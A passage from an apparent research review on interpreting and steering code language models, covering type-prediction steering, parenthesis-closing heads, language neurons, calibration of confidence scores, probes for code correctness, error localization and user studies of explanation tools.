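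| Renamed variables | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| All kinds | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A starting accuracy of zero makes steering look better than it is, as the results with random directions show. The researchers stopped editing each program as soon as the model made a mistake, so the correct type was probably still ranked near the top, and almost any disturbance could sometimes bring it back. This effect accounts for most of the success on renamed variables in the smaller model, but very little of the success on renamed types.

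Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, but that the edits prevent it from activating. There is a good argument for part of this conclusion. The same v is used for every program, and the researchers limited how often each type occurs, so v can't contain the answer `dict` for one program and `str` for another. The specific type has to come from the model's processing of the program.

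But the model may not be inferring the type from how the program uses the variable. Lucchetti and Guha acknowledge that the original files were in most of these models' training data, so steering could help a model recall the answer from a file it had seen. By construction, v is also the reverse of the edits' average effect, so it may cancel the disturbance from strange names without activating anything specific to types. Directions calculated from TypeScript worked nearly as well on Python and vice versa, which fits their explanation, but the edits were the same in both languages, so cancellation could also explain the transfer. Testing on programs written after the models' training would rule out recall.

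Steering also couldn't make vague types more precise. Some answers counted as wrong were acceptable to a type checker, such as `any`, or `dict` where the programmer had written the more specific `Config`. Steering helped less for combinations of model and kind of edit where such answers were more common (correlation −0.69).

### Strengthening the parts that count parentheses

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied an even narrower task. They gave models prompts such as this one, always with a three-digit number:

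```python
#print the string 123
print(str(str(str(123
```

The correct continuation is `))))`, which is a single token in all seven models tested. The largest have about 7 billion parameters. All seven correctly closed one or two parentheses, but most often failed with three or four, and the four GPT-2 models never got four right.

Rai and colleagues converted each attention head's and neuron's contribution to the final scores into scores for the four possible tokens, from `)` to `))))`, and checked which token it favoured. Most of the useful heads and neurons were reliable for only one number of parentheses. In CodeLlama 7B, 27 heads were at least 70% accurate on exactly one of the four versions of the task, and only one head was that accurate on all four. That head was almost always right, while the whole model averaged 96%. The researchers conclude that errors occur when many unreliable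 heads and neurons outweigh a few reliable ones.

To test this explanation, they multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five heads raised accuracy with three parentheses from 0% to 100%, and strengthening ten raised accuracy with four parentheses to about 100%. Strengthening 60 neurons had no effect on the three-parenthesis task. A neuron can raise the scores of one set of tokens when its value is positive and another set when it is negative, so it is poorly suited to separating four possible answers.

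Strengthening the heads did little harm to the models' other code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, strengthening 20 heads lowered CodeLlama's score from 30.5% to 29.9%, a loss of one problem, and raised Llama 2's from 11.6% to 17.1%, a gain of nine problems. With up to 60 heads strengthened, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

The parentheses prompts are far more uniform than real code. Within each version of the task, only the number changes, so the 150 test prompts are nearly identical to those that Rai and colleagues used to choose the heads. They acknowledge that synthetic data may exaggerate the effect. The HumanEval results show that the change is mostly harmless elsewhere, but they don't measure how many missing parentheses it would prevent in ordinary programs.

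Two further experiments help explain why interventions are unpredictable. In Pythia, two non-overlapping sets of four heads could each raise accuracy to about 100%, so removing one set might have no visible effect even if the model normally uses it. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening the ten best heads worked almost perfectly, but also strengthening five heads that do earlier steps of the same task cut accuracy to 4%, so strengthening a part can ruin the result even when the task requires that part.

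### Neurons for one programming language

Kargaran and colleagues looked for neurons tied to a whole programming language. They ran code in 11 languages, as well as English text, through CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and picked about 400 neurons per language that were active mainly in one or two languages. They then set these neurons to zero and measured how much worse the models became at predicting existing text in each language.

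In Llama 3.1, this usually affected the intended language most. C# and Java, whose activations most resemble those of other languages, were harder to separate. In CodeLlama, the method found a clearly separate set of neurons only for English. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama's additional training, mostly on code, made its neurons more widely shared.

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, tried the same selection method on Llama 3.1 8B but had the model write programs. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of three attempts passed all tests:

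| Neurons set to zero | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| 1,693 for Java | 45.0 | 51.5 | 47.8 | 33.9 | 49.5 |
| 2,752 for Python | 39.1 | 39.4 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.0 |
| 1,994 for JavaScript | 44.2 | 44.4 | 41.4 | 31.2 | 47.1 |
| 14,304 shared by all languages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the supposed JavaScript neurons improved the model's JavaScript, and removing the Python neurons hurt JavaScript far more than Python. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because Yin and colleagues removed several times as many neurons, and writing a complete program is a different test from predicting the next token of an existing one. The two tests can give different results because a single wrong token can break a program, even though a small loss spread over thousands of tokens may not break any.

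In the last row, removing only about 1% of the neurons leaves the model unable to solve a single problem. This shows that those neurons are important, but not what any of them represents, and the same caution applies to removal experiments in general.

Yin and colleagues therefore developed a different score for each neuron n and language L:

PLS(n, L) = average of |aₙ| × |∂Loss/∂aₙ| over code in L

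Here aₙ is the neuron's value. The second factor measures how strongly a small change in that value would affect the model's predictions, so a neuron that is active but has no influence scores low. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score in any other. The researchers report that removing the neurons specific to one language sharply reduces performance in that language and has little effect on the others.

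Even a clean separation of this kind wouldn't identify a syntax concept, because a "Python neuron" might respond to indentation, the keyword `def`, the names of common libraries, or all three. The number of neurons found also depends on the method. Yin and colleagues found 4,656 for Python and 315 for Go in Llama 3.1, and attribute the difference to stronger activations for Python.

### Why some changes repair code and others break it

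Repairing a closing parenthesis or a type annotation requires the right answer at one known position, but a variable's role requires several parts of a program to work together. A most-wanted holder, for example, needs a starting value, a comparison and a replacement. Pushing the model towards one of these parts can produce an `if` statement or a call to `range` without the rest of the pattern, which may be why Vasson and colleagues changed pieces of syntax more easily than complete roles.

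The successful experiments also moved the models towards answers they could already produce. Lucchetti and Guha restored predictions that had been right before the edits, and Rai and colleagues strengthened heads that already favoured the right token. Removing a variable role, by contrast, requires the model to write a working solution different from the one it would normally write, which a 2-billion-parameter model may not be able to do.

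A concept's breadth seems to matter less. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) steered three code models towards a particular programming language or library, again using the average difference between two sets of activations. This greatly increased use of the target when the prompt left the choice open, and often had an effect even when the prompt asked for a different one. A programming language is a much broader concept than a stepper. But once a model has written the first line in one language, that line makes it likely to continue in the same language, so the steering doesn't have to organise the rest of the program. Using the intended language doesn't guarantee that the program works.

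A single feature is often not enough. Vasson and colleagues needed 64 features to nearly match the accuracy of a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, and Lucchetti and Guha got better results from five layers than from one. Combining more information helps to detect a role but hasn't been enough to control it. A probe's direction draws on the whole activation, yet it was no better than an SAE feature at adding roles to working programs.

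The form of the change may matter just as much. Rai and colleagues strengthened heads at every token and did little damage, probably because a head that contributes almost nothing at some token still contributes almost nothing after doubling. Steering with a fixed direction adds the same vector whether the model is choosing an update for a variable or closing a bracket. Lucchetti and Guha avoided this by steering only at the token just before the type.

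Success is easier with synthetic prompts, since the same few heads can be right every time. Lucchetti and Guha also succeeded with natural programs from GitHub, although their edits were artificial.

The best layer also differs between models. *What, Where, and How* measured which layers respond most specifically to 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs. They were around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and layers 6 and 7 in a DeepSeek model of similar size. The order of the models was the same in both languages. A direction that fails at one layer might therefore work at another, and a researcher who moves to a new model has to search for the best layer again.

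For `countCharts`, the choice of which token to steer may matter as much as the choice of layer, because whether the model writes a loop or `string.count(character)` largely depends on whether the function's body begins with `count` or `return`. Vasson and colleagues added their directions at every token the model generated. A researcher could instead steer only the first token of the body and let the model write the rest without steering.

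## Can syntax-level signals locate errors in generated code?

Debugging generated code involves predicting whether the program is wrong, locating the fault, and explaining it. For the faulty `countCharts`, this means predicting that the program fails, locating the fault in the condition `letter = charac`, and explaining that the condition assigns where it should compare and uses a name that doesn't exist. Ordinary tools find both mistakes. A signal from the model would be more valuable for code that runs but returns the wrong result.

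A probe can predict that a program will fail without identifying the faulty line, and identifying the line doesn't explain the mistake.

### Calibration in numbers

Suppose a model gives ten lines of code a confidence of 0.9 and another ten a confidence of 0.4. If nine lines in the 0.9 group and four in the 0.4 group are correct, the model is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that only six and three are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between confidence and correctness, weighting each group by its size:

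ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |share correct − average confidence|

In this example, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. But a model that gave every line a 0.45 probability of being correct, matching the overall share of correct lines, would have an ECE of 0 and still not help anyone choose which lines to check.

The Brier score B avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct line and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier skill score compares it with B_ref, the result of always giving the overall share:

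Skill = (B_ref − B) / B_ref

In the example, B is 0.275 and B_ref is 0.2475, so the skill is −0.11. The confidences score worse than a constant 0.45, even though the lines at 0.9 were correct twice as often as those at 0.4. Replacing 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.3 raises the skill to 0.09 without changing how the lines rank by confidence.

Programmers can use ASTrust's scores to check the lowest-scoring nodes first as long as the scores put the nodes in the right order. If they accept every node above ASTrust's 0.6 threshold, they also need the scores to match how often such nodes are correct.

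### Reliable tokens, unreliable lines

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence from GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2. Codex was well calibrated when it predicted the next token of existing code, a task close to its training objective. Token probabilities averaged over longer stretches of code were much less reliable. Among GPT-3.5's line completions with an average token probability above 0.9, only 52% passed the tests. Across all its line completions, the average had a skill score of −0.87.

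ASTrust averages the same kind of probability over syntax nodes instead of lines. A node such as `if_statement` is at least as long as a typical line, so good calibration for single tokens doesn't justify trusting the node's score. Neither Spiess and colleagues nor ASTrust's developers measured calibration by node, so it is unknown whether node scores are better calibrated than line scores.

Part of the problem, as with code smells, is that the average token probability can be high even when the probability of the whole sequence is low. Multiplying the token probabilities can instead give a low score to a correct line, because other lines may also work. About half of GPT-3.5's completions that passed the tests differed from the original line.

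A common remedy is Platt scaling, which uses examples with known outcomes to fit a curve from a raw score s to a new confidence q:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Here a and b are the fitted numbers. Platt scaling raised the skill for line completion to between 0.07 and 0.09 in all three models. But on whole functions, a curve fitted to line completion lowered the average skill from 0.12 to −1.28.

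Syntax concepts may need separate curves too, because 0.6 probably carries a different risk for a parameter's name than for a comparison operator. Fitting one curve for all nodes and one for each node type, then comparing their skill on new programs, would directly test the value of syntax.

### Confident mistakes and harmless doubts

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) gives an example of a wrong program that looks natural. The task is to add up the odd values at even positions in a list. The model's program loops with `for i in range(1, len(lst), 2)`, which visits positions 1, 3, 5 and so on. Changing the `1` to `0` would fix it.

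Suppose the model gave that `1` a probability of 0.9, perhaps because the task mentions odd values, but gave only 0.3 to the first token of `sum_of_odd_elements`, its name for the running total. A tool that highlights improbable tokens would mark the name but not the error. The name's probability is low only because `total` or `result` would have worked equally well. In earlier experiments, neither the model's output probability nor its stated confidence was higher for a correct solution than for this program.

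Spiess and colleagues report a similar case from a real project. GPT-3.5 was completing a method called `clear`, which takes an optional `tag` argument, and wrote a line that keeps every job where `job.tag != tag`. The average token probability was 91%, but the line is known to be buggy. One likely reason is that calling `clear()` without a tag would keep every job that has a tag.

An accurate Scope score would have to resolve names, which could filter out these harmless uncertainties. Name resolution can't help with the `1`, which looks like any other integer in a call to `range`.

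### Predicting that a program will fail

A probe can predict failure before the model has written any code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* used 444 programming problems and the activation of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at the last token of each prompt. The probe had an AUC of 0.881, which means that, given one problem the model went on to solve and one it didn't, the probe ranked them correctly about 88% of the time.

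A probe applied before the model generates any code can't locate an error in that code, and it would give the same score to every answer to the same prompt. It may also largely measure how hard the problem is, since the study controlled for prompt length but not for the benchmark's easy, medium and hard labels.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for single SAE features at the end of the prompt that predict incorrect code. They used Gemma 2 2B and the short Python problems in MBPP. The best feature had an F1 score of 0.821, and they recommend using such features to flag programs for developers to review.

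That F1 score is much less impressive than it looks, because flagging every program as incorrect would score about the same. The model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so flagging everything would give a precision of 70.1%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 0.82. The feature did flag almost everything, with a precision of 70.3% and a recall of 98.5%. For the instruction-tuned version of the model, the feature's F1 score was 0.772, compared with about 0.76 for flagging everything. The feature's AUC of around 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5, is a better measure of its value.

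Tahimic and Cheng also found that the F1 score rose to 0.986 when they increased the randomness of the model's output, and they took this as a sign that the alarm is robust. But the score would rise just as much if nearly every program failed at that setting.

Steering with a different feature repaired 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At this model's success rate, that means about 28 repairs and 44 new failures per 1,000 problems. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. But the modified model often wrote only comments or nothing, so the direction may be needed to write code at all rather than to write it correctly.

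Ribeiro and colleagues used a harder test that rules out the difficulty of the problem as an explanation. Their method has to pick the correct program from four answers to the same task, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. It scores each program by how far its activation h points along a direction v:

v = average activation of correct programs − average activation of incorrect programs

score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

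The tests covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared two ways of finding v, several prompts, and activations from either the last token or the average over the program. Using the difference of averages to find v was the only choice that was generally better on both benchmarks. With a neutral prompt, averaging activations over the program gave 71 to 77% accuracy on BigCodeBench, which relies heavily on external libraries, against 48 to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval, the last token did better, with 65 to 75% against 50 to 64%.

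The researchers then tried to isolate the signal for correctness by making small edits to correct programs, such as changing `==` to `!=`, and keeping the edited versions that failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to these pairs distinguished correct programs from edited ones in new pairs with 83.3% accuracy. When used to choose among independently written answers, it was 19.6% accurate, which is below chance, while directions fitted to ordinary correct and incorrect answers averaged 56.7%. On HumanEval the gap was small, with 47.6% for the direction fitted to edited pairs and 52.8% for those fitted to ordinary answers.

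A direction in a model's activations can distinguish a damaged program from the original even if it can't show whether a new program works. This limits its use for debugging, because a programmer with one generated answer has no undamaged version to compare it with.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) reports the most favourable results for whole programs. Probes on activations from near the end of the answer reached an AUC of 0.90 for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems. On the version of BigCodeBench with short instructions, the best AUCs for the four models ranged from 0.64 to 0.74. In one test on LiveCodeBench answers, a probe had a Brier skill of 0.59, compared with 0.47 for the best method that adjusts the model's output probabilities.

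Klassert also tested whether probes do better when they concentrate on tokens where the model was unsure. A probe that used only high-entropy tokens had an AUC of 0.877, which was worse than the 0.896 for a probe that used only low-entropy tokens. Klassert suggests that many uncertain tokens are harmless choices, as in the variable name example. But the two groups of tokens probably differ in size, which could also affect the result.

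Each of these signals gives one score to a whole program or prompt and doesn't group code by syntax, so the studies can't show whether syntax concepts would improve the prediction.

### From a failing program to a faulty line

To test a method that locates errors, researchers need to know which tokens are wrong. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, had stronger models repair failing programs with as few changes as possible. They kept repairs that passed the tests and labelled the changed tokens as faulty. When no model found a repair, they sometimes used the benchmark's reference solution. For GPT-4o, this produced labels for 1,368 programs, including programs that were already correct.

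The size of the repairs shows that many programs don't have a single faulty spot. On HumanEval+, a model's repair replaced 7.5 tokens on average, or 16% of the program. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, it replaced 97.3 tokens, or 46%. Missing code is also hard to locate, because a forgotten statement has no token, line or node to highlight.

Gros and Devanbu trained probes on the activations of a small model that reads the generated code. The probes reached a Brier skill of about 0.2 at predicting which lines the repair would change, even for code from far larger models. For individual tokens, the skill was above 0.05, which Germany's weather service treats as the minimum for a good forecast. Because the activations come from a separate model, the probes don't measure the generator's own uncertainty.

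The study evaluates tokens, lines and whole programs but not syntax nodes, although it cites ASTrust, which works at the level of the syntax tree. The probe can score any stretch of text, so the same labels could serve to compare nodes with lines.

Klassert also labelled faulty lines by comparing programs with their repairs, and then trained probes on the generator's own activations. When the test set included correct programs, the best F1 score for finding faulty lines was only 0.32. The task became easier when the probes only had to rank the lines of programs already known to be wrong. The table shows how often a faulty line came first or among the first three:

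| Ranking method | Qwen3-Coder, first | Qwen3-Coder, first three | GPT-OSS-20B, first | GPT-OSS-20B, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score every token, use the highest in each line | 62% | 81% | 49% | 71% |
| Score only the last code token of each line | 57% | 74% | 34% | 62% |
| Random order | 38% | 59% | 19% | 38% |

Qwen3-Coder's faulty programs contain so many faulty lines that three random guesses find one 59% of the time, which makes the 81% less impressive. The probes still add useful information, and Klassert proposes using them in two stages, with one probe picking out suspicious programs and another ranking their lines.

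The table also shows that using the highest token score in each line works better than using the last token, probably because a fault often affects only a few tokens. Averaging, as ASTrust does, would dilute such a signal. This comparison is the closest these studies come to testing a grouping rule, but it groups tokens by line rather than by syntax concept.

A comparison with syntax nodes would also have to control for node size. The `function_definition` node of a faulty function always contains the error, so a method could succeed every time by highlighting the whole function. A fair test would let each method highlight the same number of tokens and count how many of them are faulty.

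### Blanking out uncertain parts of the tree

Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, used the syntax tree to decide which code to withhold. Their method replaces uncertain subtrees with holes, written `??`. The partial program stands for every program that can be made by filling the holes. In one example, a model writes a database query that joins two tables but leaves out a third that the correct query includes. The method keeps the start and end of the query but reduces the join to `JOIN ?? on ??`, which leaves room for the missing table.

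The method gives each leaf of the tree a cost of −log p, where p is the probability of its token. It then removes as little code as possible until the remaining costs add up to no more than a limit τ. Suppose a model writes `return count - 1` and gives its four tokens these invented probabilities:

| Token | `return` | `count` | `-` | `1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
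| Cost | 0.11 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.69 |

The total cost is 2.05. If τ is 0.5 and the method may make only one hole, removing the minus sign isn't enough, because it leaves a cost of 0.85. Removing the whole expression leaves `return ??`, with a cost of 0.11.

To choose τ, the researchers try different limits on examples with known answers and keep the highest one that produces few enough mistakes. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives a limit at which a reference program fits the partial program for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks. The guarantee holds only if the new tasks resemble the examples, and it applies to tasks on average, not to each program.

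To raise accuracy to 85% (ε = 0.15), the method removed about 45% of the nodes in database queries and 55% in Python programs. Without removal, the models' single best guess was right about 70% and 74% of the time, respectively. The method removes so much partly because it compares programs with one reference answer. A working solution with different variable names counts as wrong, so the method also removes code where the model's uncertainty is harmless.

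Khakhar and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that removes the least likely nodes one at a time. The simpler one removed about 55% of the nodes in queries and 65% in Python. Both methods follow the syntax tree, so the comparison shows the benefit of better optimisation but doesn't test whether using syntax helps. A version that could blank any tokens, regardless of the tree, might keep more code, but it could also produce fragments such as `print([??`, with the closing brackets missing. Khakhar and colleagues chose whole subtrees because they are easier to read.

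### Rebuilding the tree with CoHalLo

*CoHalLo* (Jia, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses syntax more directly. The researchers collected 15,000 answers from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 500 programming problems. Annotators found errors in 6,683 answers and marked the faulty lines. The researchers call these errors hallucinations, a broad use of the word that includes ordinary logic mistakes.

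CoHalLo then works in four steps:

1. It fine-tunes a small model, such as GraphCodeBERT, to detect whether a program contains an error.
2. A version of the tree probe from *AST-Probe* rebuilds a syntax tree from the detector's activations.
3. The method compares this tree with the real one from a parser. Every token in a matching subtree gets 1 point, or 1.5 points if the subtree is a control structure such as a loop or condition.
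4. It adds up the points in each line and ranks the lines from highest to lowest.

Fine-tuning should strengthen the syntactic information the detector uses to recognise errors and weaken the rest, so the parts of the tree that the probe can still rebuild should show where the fault is. With GraphCodeBERT, a faulty line ranked first for 43% of the programs, in the top three for 61%, and in the top ten for 83%.

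The scoring rule is hard to justify because it gives deeply nested code higher scores whether or not the code is wrong. If the probe rebuilds the function, loop, `if` statement, comparison and assignments in the correct version of `countCharts`, then, ignoring blocks, each token in `letter == character` gets 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 5 points, while each token in `count = 0` gets 1 + 1 = 2. Adding up the points also tends to give longer lines higher scores. Jia and colleagues sometimes say that differences between the two trees indicate an error, but their published algorithm gives points only for matches.

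Long, deeply nested lines may contain more errors, so this rule could work fairly well even without information from the detector. Ranking lines by length or depth would therefore be an essential baseline. Jia and colleagues state that CoHalLo outperforms other methods, but they compare only versions of CoHalLo built on four different detectors. They don't include a random order, a plain line score, or a sum of token scores without the tree.

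The reported measures of effort suggest a modest benefit. Reading the top-ranked 1% of the code finds 5.3% of the faulty lines, about five times the share expected by chance. But finding 20% of the faulty lines requires reading 15.5% of the code, compared with about 20% if lines are read at random.

CoHalLo's top-3 accuracy of 61% is also lower than the 81% that Klassert's probes reached without using syntax. The studies used different programs, models and labels, so the gap doesn't show that syntax makes localization worse. As with ASTrust, nobody has tested whether the syntax tree adds anything to a plain token or line score.

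### Explaining the fault

Even when a method locates an error correctly, the programmer still has to work out what is wrong. In Gros and Devanbu's main example, GPT-4o has to write a function that shifts the digits of a number to the right, or reverses them if the shift is larger than the number of digits. Its program contains one wrong token, a `>=` where it should have `>`. An ideal syntax-level method would highlight the comparison operator, which is more precise than highlighting the whole line.

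To see why the operator is wrong, a programmer has to try a case where the shift equals the number of digits. Shifting the digits of 12 by two places gives 12 again, but the faulty program reverses them and returns 21. This explanation depends on the task description, which isn't part of the syntax tree. A label such as "comparison" or "Operators" identifies the kind of code to check, but not what that code should do.

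Researchers already have some of the data they need to test whether a model's activations reveal the kind of mistake as well as its presence. Jia and colleagues sorted the errors in their programs into 7 broad and 13 narrower types, although CoHalLo only ranks lines. Ribeiro and colleagues created bugs with 20 kinds of edit, such as replacing an operator, swapping a variable or deleting a statement, so the exact change is known for every program. Even if such a test succeeded, a result such as "wrong comparison operator" would describe what to change but not why.

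## Do these explanations help people understand and debug generated code?

Only experiments with people can show whether these explanations help them understand and fix generated code. In the studies of ASTrust, CodeQ and CoCoA, participants mostly gave opinions. Studies of simpler aids, such as highlighted tokens, measured how fast people worked and how many bugs remained.

### Token sequences and syntax trees

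Palacio and colleagues tested ASTrust with a survey. They invited 50 people from industry and universities, of whom 27 finished it, and excluded three for low-quality answers. The remaining 24 looked at four Python functions completed by a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights and tried to explain any mistakes.

The survey had four versions. A control group saw only the code. The other groups also saw a row of tokens with their probabilities, a partial syntax tree with scores for the generated code, or a full tree that included the prompt. The table shows how these three groups responded:

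| Response | Token sequence | Partial tree | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information was useful or slightly useful | 75% | 68% | 63% |
| The visualization was useful for explaining the model's behaviour | 57% | 42% | 50% |
| The visualization was easy to read and use | 29% | 57% | 17% |
| The visualization was unnecessarily complex | 42% | 14% | 67% |

Participants in the study by Palacio and colleagues viewed the partial tree most favourably for readability and complexity, but the plain token sequence came first on both questions about usefulness. The paper's conclusion that participants viewed the trees most favourably is therefore too broad.

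The paper also combines the two tree groups and reports 67% for "useful or slightly useful". This is slightly too high, since pooling the answers directly gives about 65%. The combined share for "useful" alone is given as 43.6%, which can't be right because the separate groups had 39.3% and 41.7%, and a weighted average can't be higher than both.

These differences are all too small to settle which display is better. The percentages fit groups of seven, seven and six people, which would leave four in the control group. The 57% and 42% for the visualization's usefulness would then be four and three people. The 75% and 68% would be 21 and 19 of 28 answers, so one person changing two answers could produce a tie.

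The written comments explain some of the ratings. People with the partial tree wanted the details it left out, and people with the full tree complained of too much information. The functions had only 80 to 139 tokens, but their trees had 47 to 117 nodes. Participants suggested a tree with collapsible branches. They also disliked seeing scores for spaces and punctuation.

### Distrust is not the same as good judgement

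Palacio and colleagues base their strongest claim for the trees on a question about the model's reliability. Nobody in the tree groups called the model highly reliable, while 29% of the sequence group did. In the full-tree group, 67% called it "not reliable", compared with 57% in the partial-tree group and 42% in the sequence group. All four functions contained errors, so the researchers took more distrust as a sign of a better explanation.

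But someone who distrusts all generated code would give the same answer without understanding any of it. A confusing diagram could also make people trust the model less. The published results for this question leave out the control group, which could have shown how many people distrust the model after reading the code alone.

The difference could also be luck. The 29% is probably two people out of seven. If two of the 20 people in these groups would trust the model whatever they saw, the chance that both would end up in the sequence group is 7/20 × 6/19, or about 11%.

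Including correct programs would separate judgement from distrust. Suppose a programmer checks ten faulty and ten correct programs, first without an explanation and then, using a similar set, with one:

| | Faulty programs rejected | Correct programs accepted | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 65% |
| With an explanation | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 55% |

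In this invented example, the explanation made the programmer's judgement worse, but a study with only faulty programs would show an improvement from 60% to 90%.

Programmers can be much worse at judging incorrect code than correct code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge generated assertions, which are statements that check whether a condition holds. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

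Kaufman also gave some participants plain-English explanations, which had no overall benefit. Poor explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 0.58 and made people more confident. Someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 47% of the time with a poor explanation. These explanations were not based on syntax scores, but the result shows that a poor explanation can make people's judgements less accurate than no explanation would.

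The ASTrust survey collected evidence about finding errors, because participants wrote down what they thought had gone wrong. One person in the control group noticed a mistake without any scores, and suggested that the model had not seen enough examples to distinguish `=` from `==`. Someone with an explanation pointed out that `=` had a probability of only 0.0096. Palacio and colleagues see such answers as evidence that the explanations gave people insight. The answers show that people used the numbers, but to show that the numbers helped, the researchers would need to compare how many people in each group found each error, and the paper gives only examples.

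It is also unclear whether the model made all of these mistakes. At one point the paper says the errors were in the prompts, and a model that chooses probable tokens would rarely write a token with a probability of 0.0096. An error someone else put in the code may be easier to spot from its low probability than one to which the model gave a higher probability than the alternatives.

### Do people and CodeQ choose the same tokens?

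Khati and colleagues surveyed 37 people, 15 researchers and 22 students, about CodeQ. The survey included five Python completions and five Java tests, and eight of the ten were incorrect. Participants marked the input tokens they considered responsible for selected parts of the output before they saw CodeQ's rationales.

The researchers compared the two sets of tokens with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one:

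J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In one of the paper's examples, CodeQ's rationale for `else` has seven tokens: `Python`, `if`, `If`, a line break, `self`, `context` and `=`. If a participant marked `if`, `If` and `True`, the two sets would share two of their eight distinct tokens. Their similarity would be 2/8, or 0.25, on a scale where identical sets score 1.

The similarity was 0.074 for Python completions and 0.306 for Java tests. Both values are low, but the formula gives lower scores to sets of different sizes. If the participant marks only `if`, the similarity is 1/7, or 0.14, even though the rationale contains that token.

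Comparing these values with chance would help to interpret them. Three tokens picked at random from a 50-token prompt have an average similarity of about 0.05 to a seven-token rationale. The 0.074 for Python could therefore be close to chance, depending on the lengths of the prompts and the token sets. The similarity between two participants' choices would be just as informative. If people agree with each other no more than they agree with CodeQ, we can infer little about the model from the low score.

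Khati and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a gap between the model's reasoning and that of human developers. The similarity score is also consistent with two other explanations. The greedy search may have chosen tokens that the model doesn't normally need, or participants may have marked what would matter to them rather than what they thought had influenced the model.

A researcher could test whether CodeQ's rationale is a good explanation by changing the tokens CodeQ chose, then the tokens people chose, and comparing the effects on the original model's prediction. If CodeQ's tokens matter more, the rationale is probably a good explanation of a model that works differently from people. If neither set matters more than randomly chosen tokens, the rationale is a poor explanation, and the people were wrong about the model too.

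Participants were much more likely to agree with CodeQ's rationales than to produce similar ones themselves. After seeing the rationales, 53.6% agreed with those for Python and 62% with those for Java.

The survey also asked about possible uses:

| Possible use | Agreed that CodeQ would be useful |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a code model | 89% |
| Interpreting a model's output | 84% |
| Inferring causal relationships between input and output | 81% |
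| Choosing training and test data | 68% |
| Debugging a code model | 56% |

Participants supported debugging least, which here means finding problems in a model rather than in a program the model wrote. They gave their opinions of these uses without trying them. Researchers could test the most popular use directly by fine-tuning one model on data chosen with CodeQ's help and another on an equal amount of randomly chosen data, then comparing the code the two models write.

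Participants in the survey said whether each output was correct before they saw CodeQ's rationales. They weren't asked again afterwards, so the survey didn't measure whether the rationales improved their judgements. Khati and colleagues acknowledge that the study didn't compare CodeQ with another explanation method or test it in a real programming task.

### Explaining which language a program is in

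In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, three researchers with experience in programming languages evaluated CoCoA's explanations. For each piece of code, they saw the model's guess of the programming language, the most influential token, a word cloud of that token's cluster, and an explanation written by a language model. They then answered whether the token alone indicates the language and whether the information about the cluster helps.

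The token alone was enough in 24.3% of cases, and the cluster helped in a further 37.0%. In the remaining 38.7%, neither gave a satisfactory explanation. The annotators agreed moderately well, with Fleiss' kappa values of 0.577 and 0.525 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The paper describes the result as an improvement of 37 percentage points. But this count can't show harm, because a case in which the token was already enough still counts as a success even if the cluster is misleading. The researchers could separate the cluster's effect from the written explanation's by giving another group an explanation written from only the code and the token.

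The task is also very different from debugging. A programmer who has asked for a Python function already knows the language, and knowing why a model recognises Python won't show them that an operator is wrong.

### Highlighting tokens while people fix code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) measured how people used a model's token probabilities. They gave 30 programmers at a technology company three short Python problems, each with a faulty solution from OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer worked on one problem without highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on tokens that other programmers had tended to change.

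For the last kind of highlight, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to fix the same solutions, with six working on each problem. They highlighted a token if at least four of the six had edited it. To make the comparison fair, they set the probability threshold at 0.694, which highlighted almost the same number of characters.

| Result | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens others had edited |
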